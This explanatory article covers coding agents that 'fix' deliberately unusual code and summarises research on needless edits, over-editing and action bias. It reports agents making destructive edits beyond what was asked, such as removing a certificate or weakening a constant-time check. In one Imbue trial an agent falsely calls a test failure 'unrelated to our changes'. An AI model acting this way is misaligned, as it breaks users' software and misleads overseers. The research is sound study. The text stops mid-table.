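# Coding agents that rewrite deliberately unusual code as if it were a bug

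## What deliberately unusual code is, and what counts as a false fix

Coding agents are language models that read a software project, run commands and edit files to carry out tasks such as fixing bugs, adding features and cleaning up old code. They can mistakenly "repair" code that looks defective but that somebody wrote that way for a reason. The repair removes the behavior the odd code was there to provide.

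Suppose a Python login module compares a secret token from a returning user's browser with the token the server expects. It uses the library function `compare_digest`, where most programmers would write `==`. Both give the same answer, but according to Python's *hmac* documentation, `compare_digest` does not stop early when the contents differ. An attacker who can time a comparison that does stop early may learn how much of a guess was right. A developer then asks an agent to tidy the module. The agent sees a function call where a simple operator would give the same result, so it swaps in `==`, deletes the unused import, and runs the tests. The tests all pass and the login page works as before, but the module is no longer protected against this timing attack.

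A coding agent has two parts, a language model and a harness. The model decides what to do next. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, a system prompt and permissions, and chains its actions together. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. The agent's output is a patch, a set of lines to add, change or remove in particular files. A project's test suite is its collection of automatic checks, each of which runs some of the code and passes or fails.

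An instruction file is a text file of project advice that the harness gives the agent at the start of each session. Claude Code's instruction file is CLAUDE.md. The common format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its website. The sample file there includes an instruction to fix errors "until the whole suite is green", which is sensible in nearly every project but harmful if a project keeps a failing test on purpose.

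### Defining a deliberate oddity

Code, data or configuration is a deliberate oddity if it differs from what a competent reader would expect to find there, somebody chose it for a reason, and that reason still holds. What counts as odd depends a little on the reader, who is assumed here to be a good general programmer without the local knowledge. The `compare_digest` call qualifies, although a security engineer would find it unremarkable and would be alarmed by `==`.

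The third condition, that the reason for the code still holds, often depends on somebody else's system, and in those cases reading the code more carefully won't settle it. Suppose a team adds a half-second delay because a payment provider's server rejects requests that arrive too quickly, and the provider later repairs its server. The delay still looks strange and the team did choose it, but the reason for it is gone, so deleting it is good housekeeping. Yet nothing in the team's repository changed when the provider repaired its server.

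Accidental behavior that people have come to rely on is harder to classify. A function might return its results in alphabetical order only because of how an early version stored them. Nobody promised that order, but with enough users, somebody's program will depend on it. By the second condition, the order is not yet a deliberate oddity, since nobody chose it. It becomes one when a maintainer notices the dependence and decides to keep the order. An agent that "corrects" the order before then still breaks users' programs. The distinction matters for prevention, though, because until a maintainer makes that decision, there is no recorded reason for an agent to find.

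Sometimes nobody can explain an odd line of code, because its author has left and the commit message is just "fix". The three conditions depend on what is true of the code, not on what anyone knows about it, so the line is still either deliberate or not, even if the people looking at it can't tell which. Atomic Object's *Chesterton's Fence and Writing Code Comments*, a developer's account on a software consultancy's blog, describes a case of this kind. Two programmers were trying to rescue a system that had run out of memory. They found a step that gathered a whole run's data into memory and then wrote it all out again, and one of them thought it was left over from an earlier design. When they looked more closely, they saw that the step also stopped two items with the same key from getting through, which nothing else in the system guaranteed. They apparently never found out whether its author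 had intended that.

The fence in that title comes from *The Thing*, a book of essays by Chesterton (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and proposes to remove it. A wiser reformer replies, "I certainly won't let you clear it away", and sends the first one off to find out what the fence is for. Once the first reformer can explain its use, the second may allow its removal, though programmers often quote the passage only as a rule for leaving things alone. Chesterton adds that someone who knows the history may rightly conclude that the purposes were bad, have become bad or are "no longer served". The two programmers similarly recommended removing the memory-intensive step after checking that nothing downstream would change, and they left a comment about the risk.

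Chesterton argued that someone must have had a reason for building a fence, because fences do not grow by themselves and sleepwalkers do not build them. This is less safe to assume about software, because programmers paste in code they do not understand and abandon designs halfway, and what is left can look just like a deliberate choice. The principle still supports looking for a reason before deciding whether to change the code, but there may not be one.

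### False fixes and missed fixes

A false fix is an edit that "repairs" deliberately unusual code and so defeats its purpose. A missed fix is the opposite error, in which the agent leaves a real defect in place because it mistakes the defect for deliberate code.

| | The agent edits it | The agent keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate oddity | False fix | Correct restraint |
| Real defect | Correct repair, if the edit is sound | Missed fix |

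An evaluation should count missed bugs as well as false fixes, since an agent that never edited anything would make no false fixes. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) measured something close to both in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that the developers' own patch had already fixed, so the right response was to end the task without changing executable code. Across five models, the agents changed the code anyway in 35 to 65% of cases. In a second set of 150 tasks, the repository held an incorrect fix that still needed work. Given the same plain prompt in both sets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited needlessly in 35% of the first and wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of the second. These percentages are evidence of poor judgement about when to edit, but they are not rates of false fixes. The correct code in the first set was not necessarily unusual,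 and the agents that wrongly held back in the second probably thought the bug had already been fixed, not that the behaviour was intended.

An edit that the user asked for is not a false fix, even when it removes a protection. If a developer writes "use `==` here, this value isn't secret", the agent is carrying out the developer's decision. But an agent that weakens a login check when asked only to "tidy this module" has made a false fix, because the developer didn't ask for weaker security.

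The request can also make an ordinary repair a false fix. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) asked a model to rewrite functions while keeping any security holes they contained. The prompt told the model, in capital letters, not to fix or remove existing vulnerabilities. It also told the model not to add missing bounds checks, which keep a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. In most programs, a maintainer would want an agent to add a missing bounds check, but here adding one would have spoiled the data.

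Harmless style changes, such as renaming a variable or reformatting deliberately unusual code without affecting its purpose, also fall outside the definition. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) examines agents that mix refactoring, which is restructuring code without changing what it does, into their bug fixes. Its rubric covers both whether the fix needs the refactoring and whether the refactoring is safe, which includes keeping behaviour the same. Under this rubric, unnecessary refactorings should be removed even if they are safe, so the `==` edit would be removed if it appeared in an unrelated bug fix. In a tidying task, restructuring is the whole job, so the test of need no longer applies. A reviewer who then checks only for safety could well conclude that the logic is unchanged and approve the edit.

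Edits that a task did not require usually change what the program does. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful agent runs by undoing the blocks of each final patch one at a time and rerunning the task's tests after each reversal. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the tests still passed without about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch. Further inputs showed that 89% of these unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising or suppressing an error. The rest were guards that had no effect and duplicate checks. An unrequested change of behaviour is a false fix only if the old behaviour was there for a reason, and the study did not try to determine whether it was.

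### Why tests rarely notice

A typical test gives the code an input and checks the output. `compare_digest` and `==` return the same result for any two tokens, so no number of these tests can detect that one has replaced the other. This matters more for agents than for people because developers may run agents in what Anthropic calls a verification loop, where the developer supplies a check, such as the test suite, and the agent keeps working until the check passes. If the check doesn't cover a line's purpose, the agent can remove the line and still pass.

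Tests miss many behaviour changes, even ones they could detect. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six older models, including GPT-4o and CodeLlama, simplify or speed up short Python programs. Dristi and Dwyer then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted any mismatch in output as a failure. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 changed the program's behaviour, and 202 of those 933 (about 22%) had passed every existing test.

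Tests cover human-written code no better. When Goel and colleagues undid blocks of the developers' own patches, the task tests still passed for 33% of the blocks. After they added probes that compared behaviour directly, only 3% still looked unneeded, so most of the blocks that the tests had missed did affect the code's behaviour.

More inputs would narrow these gaps but would not help with the login module. By Dristi and Dwyer's measure, replacing `compare_digest` with `==` is a flawless rewrite because the outputs always match. Mathematical proof does not help either. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents running in Codex CLI and Claude Code write security software along with machine-checked proofs about it, and the proof tool proved 49,280 separate obligations. None of them covered constant-time execution, meaning a running time that does not depend on the secret, because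 a program can compute the right answer and still leak secrets through its timing. Philipp therefore added a separate pass/fail check to the agents' loop, built from two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect.

The wider pattern also appears in security work. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), every confirmed failure passed the study's first two levels of verification but missed the task's security intent. In 41 of them, about a quarter, the agent introduced a vulnerability that was not in the original input.

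Timing is only one purpose of unusual code that tests may not check. Some code supports a processor that the test machine doesn't have, and some supports outside users' programs that the maintainers have never seen. A pinned dependency, an outside library fixed at one exact version, may be there for a build that someone will run next year. So may a vendored library, a copy of an outside library kept inside the repository, sometimes with local changes. A sample program may contain a security hole for students to find. When a test is meant to fail, a fully passing suite may be a sign of damage. The table lists the common kinds of deliberately unusual code. Much of the evidence in its last column comes from outside an ordinary test run, and some of it appears only after release.

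| Kind of oddity | What it protects | What would reveal its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time comparison | A secret, against an attacker who measures time | A timing check such as TIMECOP or dudect |
| Code written for particular bits or hardware | Speed, or correct results on that hardware | A benchmark, or a run on the hardware itself |
| Compatibility workaround, or a bug kept on purpose | Outside programs that depend on the behaviour | Tests against those programs, or complaints from their users |
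| Pinned dependency | Builds that keep working in the same way | A clean build from scratch, or the return of a known conflict |
| Vendored library with local changes | A correction that the original library lacks | A comparison with the earlier copy, or a test of the local change |
| Test meant to fail | The record of a known defect, or proof that a checker can detect one | A check that the test still fails |
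| Program or file meant to be broken | A lesson, or sample data for a security tool | An attempt to exploit the flaw, or a run of the tool that should find it |

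## Why agents edit code that needs no change

Researchers have studied when coding agents edit code that they should have left alone. They tested correct code in general, not deliberately unusual code, so their figures don't measure how often agents rewrite such code as if it were a bug. Agents may well make unnecessary edits to deliberately unusual code more often, because it also contains something that looks like a defect.

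### Bug reports that are out of date

In May 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues released FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 already-fixed bugs drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. Agents made needless edits in 35 to 65% of cases. The five models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each running in its maker's harness. The conditions were easy, since the developers' fix was the most recent commit and the agent could run the project's tests without installing anything.

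When counting edits, Gloaguen and colleagues ignored comments, documentation, test files and any file without a code suffix such as `.py`. This is reasonable for stale bug reports, since an agent might add a test to confirm the fix. But the same rule would miss some false fixes. An agent that raised a pinned version in `requirements.txt`, or changed a test that was supposed to fail so that it passed, would count as having left the code alone.

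Two of the models were tested with four prompts. The first was just the bug report. The second told the agent to edit the codebase, and the third told it to reproduce the bug and then fix it. The fourth told it to reproduce the bug and then fix it or, if the bug was absent, "report that and don't make changes". The first and fourth prompts were also tested on 150 half-fixed tasks, where a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had already applied a patch that did not work. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent edited executable code, which would ideally be 0% for correct code and 100% for half-fixed code.

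| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, correct code | GPT-5.4 mini, correct code | Sonnet 4.6, half-fixed code | GPT-5.4 mini, half-fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35% | 39.5% | 29.3% | about 23% |
| Edit the codebase | 43.5% | 63.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce, then fix | 34.5% | 52.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce, then fix or make no changes | 19.5% | 11.5% | 18.7% | 6.4% |

When told to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet 4.6 edited correct code about as often as before, and GPT-5.4 mini edited it more often. Needless edits fell only when the prompt also said that making no change was acceptable.

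Records of Sonnet 4.6's runs suggest that the agent made many of its needless edits despite having already noted that the reported bug was gone. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the agent's actions into ten kinds of behaviour, and checked its labels against 50 runs they had labelled by hand (precision was 80.5% and recall was 75%). In 79.5% of runs under the third prompt and 81% under the fourth, Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. Although these rates were similar, it edited the code in 34.5% of runs under one prompt and 19.5% under the other.

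Agents often found something else to fix. When they were given only the bug report, 87.1% of the runs that ended in a needless edit included a fix for a similar problem that the report had not mentioned. ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich group behind the benchmark, describes a run in which GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported bug. The model then imagined a bug in unrelated code and committed a change there without checking whether it did anything. Deliberately unusual code is especially at risk, because an agent looking for a second thing to fix will probably pick whatever looks most wrong.

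Evidence that the bug was gone reduced needless edits. Given only the bug report, Sonnet had checked the project's history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, compared with 31.4% of the runs where it edited. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and left the agent to install the project itself, its needless edits rose from 35% to 50%. When they added a passing test for the reported bug, needless edits fell to 27.3%.

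Extra reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention (ending the task without changing executable code) rose from 61.5% to 65.8% across four effort settings, with a margin of error of about seven points. Coding skill may not help much either. In an earlier test on 235 tasks, ETH SRI found that a model's restraint did not correlate with its coding scores, but correlated better with its results on BullshitBench, which tests whether models push back against nonsensical requests.

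The half-fixed tasks show that the agents' edits depended little on whether the code needed changing. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 edited the correct repositories slightly more often than the half-fixed ones, and GPT-5.4 mini did so by a wider margin. The two sets differ in size, and the half-fixed set contains only tasks that GPT-5 nano had failed, so a gap of a few points means little. But a good maintainer would have edited almost none of the correct repositories and almost all of the half-fixed ones.

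The fourth prompt made Sonnet edit less often but no better at choosing which repositories to edit. Sonnet edited 19.5% of the correct repositories and 18.7% of the half-fixed ones. The prompt did harm only where the code already contained something that looked like a fix. Sonnet resolved 72.5% of ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix, compared with 72% before.

### Correct work that somebody blames

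In FixedBench, the agent can check the complaint by running the code and seeing that the bug is gone, but often an agent has no way to check. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks of this harder kind. Each run begins with correct work that the agent has either just built and checked or inherited with records of why it is the way it is. The agent then finds a false claim in a message, file or log that this work caused some failure, with no remedy named. The reasons for the work stay in the workspace, but the facts that would refute the claim are in an outside system that the agent can't reach. The right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

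Some of these tasks resemble cases of deliberately unusual code. In one, a billing library calculates in whole cents so that the shares of a split charge always add up to the total. According to a planted ledger excerpt, this arithmetic disagrees with the finance department's figures, and the damaging response is to rewrite it with decimal shares, each rounded separately. In another task, a payments service pins its cryptography library to one release. According to a forged security notice, the registry has withdrawn that release, and the recommended upgrade is incompatible with the service. Both tasks include a recorded reason for the code and a plausible complaint against it.

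Mao and colleagues measured harm by what happened after each run, regardless of what the agent wrote about its own work. Before running any model, they fixed a list of events that depend on the work. After each run, they replayed those events on whatever the agent had left behind, and the harm score was the share that failed. In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's approved certificate for a mismatch. The replay makes 60 secure connections to the site, which all succeed if the agent leaves the certificate in place and all fail if the agent removes it. This kind of measure could catch false fixes that a project's own tests miss, but whoever writes the list has to know what the code is for.

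Running in Claude Code, 14 models damaged the correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.66% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. The weakest models mostly accepted the blame and then made the change. The stronger ones often did something stranger. In 11.52% of all its runs, which is more than half of its damaging ones, Claude Opus 5 had cited the evidence for keeping the work before it went on to damage it. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would disable secure connections. It removed it anyway. (Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the agents had used the evidence and accepted the blame. It agreed with human experts in 85 to 88% of the runs that they audited.)

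A written explanation is not enough to protect odd code, because an agent can find the explanation, repeat it correctly and still make the edit. The location of the claim that the code is wrong also matters. When Mao and colleagues put that claim in the project's own standing files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Work that agents had built and verified in the same session was not protected either. They used the evidence less well on that work than on inherited work, although the average harm was about one point lower.

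Three safeguards greatly reduced the damage when Mao and colleagues tested them on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. The two models together had damaged the work in 41.89% of runs in those harnesses.

- A rule in the session told the agent not to undo verified work without new evidence that it could check in the workspace. Damage fell to 13.15% of runs.
- A gate in the harness held back destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Damage fell to 11.91%.
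- A version of the gate that switched on only when the recent transcript already looked like a false confession, or like neglect of the evidence, brought damage down to 10.82%.

However, every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so refusing to act is always right. The results don't show how often these safeguards would make an agent defend work that really was broken. FixedBench gives some reason to worry about this, because the prompt that best prevented needless edits there also led agents to leave broken code unfixed more often.

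### Requests to explain and repair

Asking a model to repair code can lead it to assume that something is wrong, even if nobody has falsely claimed that there is a bug. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. They used more than 700 tasks from three standard collections, and each task had a correct version and a buggy one. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation. The third asked the model, if it answered no, to explain the fault and supply a corrected function.

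On HumanEval, one of the three collections, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct functions under the first prompt, 58.5% under the second and 73.2% under the third. It also became stricter with buggy functions, but it had little room to improve there. On the larger MBPP collection, its wrong rejections rose from 184 under the first prompt to 451 under the third, while its wrong acceptances fell by at most 19.

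Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, and two of the models rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval functions when they had to explain their verdicts. The full prompt, which also asked for a repair, raised the rate of wrong rejections for all five models on all three collections compared with the plain question. This prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the repair, so the expectation of having to repair something presumably affected the verdict.

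Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the models gave in 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the models claimed that the logic was faulty, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14.1%, they said the function broke a requirement that was not in the specification, and in 13.2% they claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where "less than or equal to" belonged. They rarely complained about style or speed. The invented requirements are probably the most dangerous for deliberately unusual code, which will always seem to break an unwritten rule because it departs from convention.

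Changing the question can help models recognize correct code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier version of this work, Jin and Chen (2025) dropped the repair step and had the model describe what the requirement demanded, describe what the code did, and then compare the two. GPT-4o correctly accepted 85.4% of the HumanEval functions this way, against 52.4% with the yes-or-no question and 11% when it had to explain and repair. The gain did not hold for every model and collection. GPT-4o's scores on the yes-or-no question also differ a good deal between the two versions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than any one figure. All of the models tested in both versions are now old.

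Some teams build this request into their workflow, with one agent reviewing the code and another fixing whatever the reviewer finds. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a trial of such a loop on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench. One part of the trial used 15 tasks that a coding agent had solved completely. The reviewer raised issues in eight, mostly asking for more tests, and after the fixer responded, one of the eight no longer passed.

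In an example from the wider trial, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values, and the reviewer asked only for extra tests. The fixer, Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which nobody had mentioned. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet wrote that the failure was "unrelated to our changes", although its change to the rounding had caused it.

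Longer reviews made this worse. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it received the reviewer's full reasoning, compared with 19 when it received only a summary. Opus changed 11 lines with the full reasoning and 9 with the summary. Imbue then replaced "Fix the issues identified" with wording that let the fixer skip anything it was not confident about, and Sonnet's worst regressions disappeared. The trial was small, and the review loop also helped on one task, where the reviewer found a real problem and every version of the fixer repaired it. But the remedy resembles the one in FixedBench, where agents also held back more once the instructions allowed them to.

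### Extra edits inside a real bug fix

Often the code does contain a bug, but the agent may also change the correct code around it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair, which never touched more than two lines. In one example, the fix was to correct a single boundary value, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and handling for missing values. Both versions pass the same five tests.

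Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the kinds of extra edits in 530 repairs that passed the tests but changed far more than necessary. The repairs came from five leading models, and a repair could have several labels.

- 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks.
- 63.2% solved the task afresh instead of patching the fault.
- 34.7% changed what the function returned, its side effects or how it treated its inputs.

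The third group is closest to a false fix, because other code may depend on the old behaviour. An added check can do similar damage, such as by rejecting an unusual input that the original author meant to allow.

The models made their largest unnecessary rewrites when fixing list-slicing bugs, even though they fixed these more reliably than other kinds of bug. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models treat a slicing bug as a sign of wider problems, such as missing checks or unsafe indexing, and so rewrite more of the function. If they are right, a model is more likely to rewrite deliberately unusual code when there is a real bug nearby.

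As in FixedBench, changing the prompt's wording reduced over-editing, but extra reasoning did not do so reliably. Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. On average, this cut the share of the function's words and symbols changed beyond the smallest repair from about 20% to 13%. The models also fixed 2.3 percentage points more of the bugs. The effect of reasoning depended on the model and the prompt.

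Agents also restructure code while fixing bugs, though less often than people do. *Refactoring Runaway* compares 3,691 agent patches for Java projects with the developers' own patches for the same 128 issues. Some refactoring appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers'. In 10.65% of cases, the agent refactored where the developer had not. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison still shows that developers often refactor while fixing bugs, and models could have picked up the habit from their training code. The difference may be that a developer who restructures a familiar file often knows which of its odd parts matter.

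A few cases are far more extreme than these averages. *Refactoring Runaway* describes a pull request where the task was to remove three lines of dead code and the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. A reviewer has little chance of noticing that a patch that size removed one piece of deliberately unusual code. In another pull request, the task was to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, and the agent added so much defensive code that the maintainers had to tell it to keep its changes to "absolute minimum".

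Models seem to make smaller repairs when they know how a bug arose. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, studied 200 bugs caused by changes that broke something that used to work. When they showed GPT-4o the change that caused each bug, it repaired 39 of them, 1.6 times as many as the best method without that information. They also concluded from reading the repairs that the model made fewer unnecessary modifications.

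### Training on tasks that always need a patch

Gloaguen and colleagues use the term "action bias" for the tendency to change code that needs no change, and they suspect that training causes it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. For coding models, a typical task is to fix a bug, and the model succeeds if the tests pass afterwards. If every task contains a bug, leaving the code alone never earns a reward. This explanation is plausible, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not train a model to test it.

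*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 5,274 short programs, each with one faulty line. In the standard version of the training, the reward depended only on whether the tests passed. The paper then asked each model to fix 1,512 correct programs. The table shows how often the models returned them unchanged.

| Training | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
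|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 30.6% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| Reward for passing tests | 19.3% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
| Reward for passing tests and for editing only the lines that needed it | 48.0% | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| Reward for passing tests, plus some correct programs to leave alone | 73.7% | 71.8% | – |

The last row is the most direct test of the explanation. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs to the training set and rewarded the model for changing them as little as possible. The prompt did not indicate that any of the code might be correct. The share of correct programs that the smallest model left alone rose from 19.3% to 73.7%, but it fixed only 50.6% of real bugs, compared with 55.1% for the model trained only to pass tests.

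This experiment is good evidence that training only on broken code makes models more likely to edit correct code, and that adding correct code to the mix reverses the effect. It does not show that such training causes most of the problem. The released models already edited about two thirds of the correct programs before Zhan and colleagues trained them, and training with the standard reward added only 4 to 11 percentage points. Similar training at Qwen may explain some of that initial rate, but this experiment can't separate its effect from other causes.

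The wording of the request mattered at least as much. When Zhan and colleagues used a prompt like the fourth one in FixedBench, the untrained 4-billion model left 68.3% of correct programs alone, up from 30.6%. With the same kind of prompt, the version trained only to pass tests left 51.4% alone. So the models could hold back when the prompt invited them to, but the standard training made them less responsive to such prompts. The 9-billion model's reasoning during repairs hints at this. After the standard training, it inferred from the prompt that a bug must exist more than twice as often as before. The smallest model showed no such rise.

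After the standard training, all three models edited more of the correct programs than before but broke fewer of them. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of correct programs that failed their tests after its edits fell from 18.7% to 11.4%. This gives little assurance about deliberately unusual code, because tests often do not cover the purpose of such code.

The half-fixed tasks in FixedBench are harder to explain by training. Agents left the code unchanged in most of them. A model that had learned always to submit a patch would have edited it. Perhaps the agents took the existing patch as a sign that somebody had already done the job. If so, training may teach them something closer to "make the task look finished" than to "always edit", but nobody has tested this.

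Newer and larger models still have the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, left 48% of the correct programs in Zhan and colleagues' test unchanged, about the same as the small models with the improved reward. Reward is also not the only possible cause. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to improve things by adding rather than removing, and that language models have inherited this tendency, which might help to explain the extra checks. Models may also tend to write code in the most common way, and this could matter more than a general tendency to edit when the code is unusual on purpose.

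## How training on common code affects unusual code

A language model learns to write code by predicting the next token (a short piece of text, such as an operator or part of a name) in a huge collection of existing programs. It becomes likely to predict forms of code that appear often in that collection. This may cause some false fixes, because a model that rewrites a file could replace an unusual form with the usual one. It could do so without any action bias, for example while renaming a variable elsewhere in the file.

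This hypothesis has four premises, and each needs different evidence.

- Models learn which forms of code are common. The best evidence would be cases where a model writes the common form even though it is wrong.
- Deliberately unusual code is rare in its setting. Showing this would take a count of both forms in the training data. It may seem true by definition, but code that surprises a general programmer can be common in its own field, as `compare_digest` is in security work.
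- A rare form looks like a slip to a model when a common one would fit in the same place. To test this, researchers could have models judge pairs of correct programs that differ only in which form they use.
- Rewriting turns rare forms into common ones more often than the reverse. To test this, researchers could have models rewrite files and then compare the odd lines before and after.

There is good evidence that models learn common forms of code, but the evidence that this leads them to rewrite deliberately unusual code is mostly indirect. Some of the experiments below made code unusual by changing what familiar names or operators meant, but none tested whether models editing a real project keep code that a developer made unusual for a good reason.

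### How a rewrite can lose a rare token

When a model writes code, it gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far, including the request and the original file. The chance that it reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens.

In an invented example, a function averages the readings from a sensor but skips the first one because the sensor is still warming up. It therefore uses `readings[1:]`, where most averaging functions would use `readings`. Suppose a model writing this function from scratch would add the `[1:]` only 2% of the time. When it can see the original, it mostly copies, so the probability rises to 80%. The function's other 200 tokens are ordinary, and the model copies each with a probability of 99.99%.

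If the model rewrites the whole function, it copies all 200 ordinary tokens correctly about 98% of the time (0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98), but it drops the `[1:]` 20% of the time. The rare `[1:]` is therefore about ten times as likely to change as all the ordinary tokens together. If a file had five such places, only about a third of rewrites would keep them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

A targeted edit is safer because the model writes only the replacement lines, and the editing tool leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If the edit covers 4 of the function's 40 lines, chosen at random, it includes the odd line about 10% of the time, so the chance of losing the `[1:]` falls from 20% to about 2%.

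This simplifies how agents edit code. They don't choose lines at random, and an odd line may attract an edit. A model set to always choose the likeliest token would keep the `[1:]` every time if its probability were 80%, and lose it every time if its probability were 40%. An agent may also decide before editing that the `[1:]` is a mistake, and then a small edit can remove it as easily as a rewrite can.

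Models change many more lines than they need to. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) planted up to four one-line bugs in each of 5,751 programs and told models to make minimal edits. It measured precision, roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex each fixed about 76% of the programs, but Claude's precision was 71.8% and GPT-5.1-Codex's was 39.7%. Claude Code, which could run the tests, reached only about 50% precision. These figures show how much models rewrite correct code, but not whether the new lines were more conventional than the old ones.

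### Familiar tasks with altered logic

If models rely on common solutions, they should struggle when a familiar-looking task needs a different one. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two standard collections of Python tasks, the fairly simple MBPP+ and the harder BigCodeBench. For each task, GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in the reference solution, such as a constraint, and adjusted the task description to match. The new task looked much like the old one but needed a different solution.

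Zhang and colleagues combined two measurements into an index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = similarity × relative drop in accuracy

Similarity is how closely the model's answers to the altered tasks resemble the original solutions. The relative drop is the share of its original accuracy that the model loses on the altered tasks. For example, Llama 4 Maverick solved 48.6% of the original BigCodeBench tasks and about 29% of the altered ones, a relative drop of 0.395. Multiplying that by its similarity of 0.236 gives an index of 0.093.

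The table gives the index for the Qwen-2.5-Instruct family of models. The smallest model solved too few of the original BigCodeBench tasks to have a meaningful score on that benchmark.

| Parameters | MBPP+ (easier) | BigCodeBench (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.072 | – |
| 1.5 billion | 0.060 | 0.144 |
| 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.140 |
| 7 billion | 0.024 | 0.130 |
| 14 billion | 0.011 | 0.084 |
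| 32 billion | 0.000 | 0.114 |

The problem almost disappeared in the largest model on the easier tasks. It shrank less on the harder tasks, where the largest model did worse than the second largest. Larger models may therefore handle an unusual requirement well in simple code but still miss it in complicated code.

Models lost an average of 45.9% of their accuracy when the logic of the BigCodeBench tasks changed, but only 5.4% when GPT-5 reworded the original tasks without changing their meaning, so new wording does not explain the drop. Difficulty probably does not explain it either, because programmers rated about equal numbers of the altered tasks as easier and as harder.

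It is less clear that the models were falling back on the original solutions. Average similarity on BigCodeBench was only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the models may have gotten many of the tasks wrong in some other way. Zhang and colleagues also say that their index can't show whether a task was in a model's training data.

Their training experiment comes closer to testing cause. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate reference solutions and then tested it on tasks it had not seen. Its accuracy on original tasks rose only from 25.9% to 27.6%, but its index rose from 0.072 to 0.182. When they instead rewarded the model for code that worked, accuracy reached 26.8% and the index only 0.080. Imitating standard solutions apparently made the model rely on them more, even on new problems.

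In all of these tests, the model wrote new code from a description. A coding agent usually has the unusual code in its context, which should make that code easier to keep.

### Familiar bugs

Models tend to write common code, whether or not it is correct. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models on 546 known bugs from Java projects, giving them each file up to the faulty line and asking them to continue. GPT-4o's output was an exact match for the corrected line in 151 cases and for the original bug in 152. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, matched the corrected line in 76 cases and the bug in 65.

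Some of this was probably memorisation, since the bugs come from Defects4J, a collection researchers have used for years. GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug in 28% of cases on Defects4J, but in only 6% on a newer collection of bugs from 2021 to 2023. The collections may differ in other ways too.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, a public collection of code used to train the StarCoder2 models, for 16,899 one-statement Java bugs and their fixes. Neither the bug nor the fix appeared for 67% of the pairs. Only the fix appeared for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

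They then compared the probabilities StarCoder2-7B gave the two versions when it had seen only one of them. The result depended on how they scored a line.

| Score for each version | Fix scored higher, only fix seen | Fix scored higher, only bug seen |
|---|---|---|
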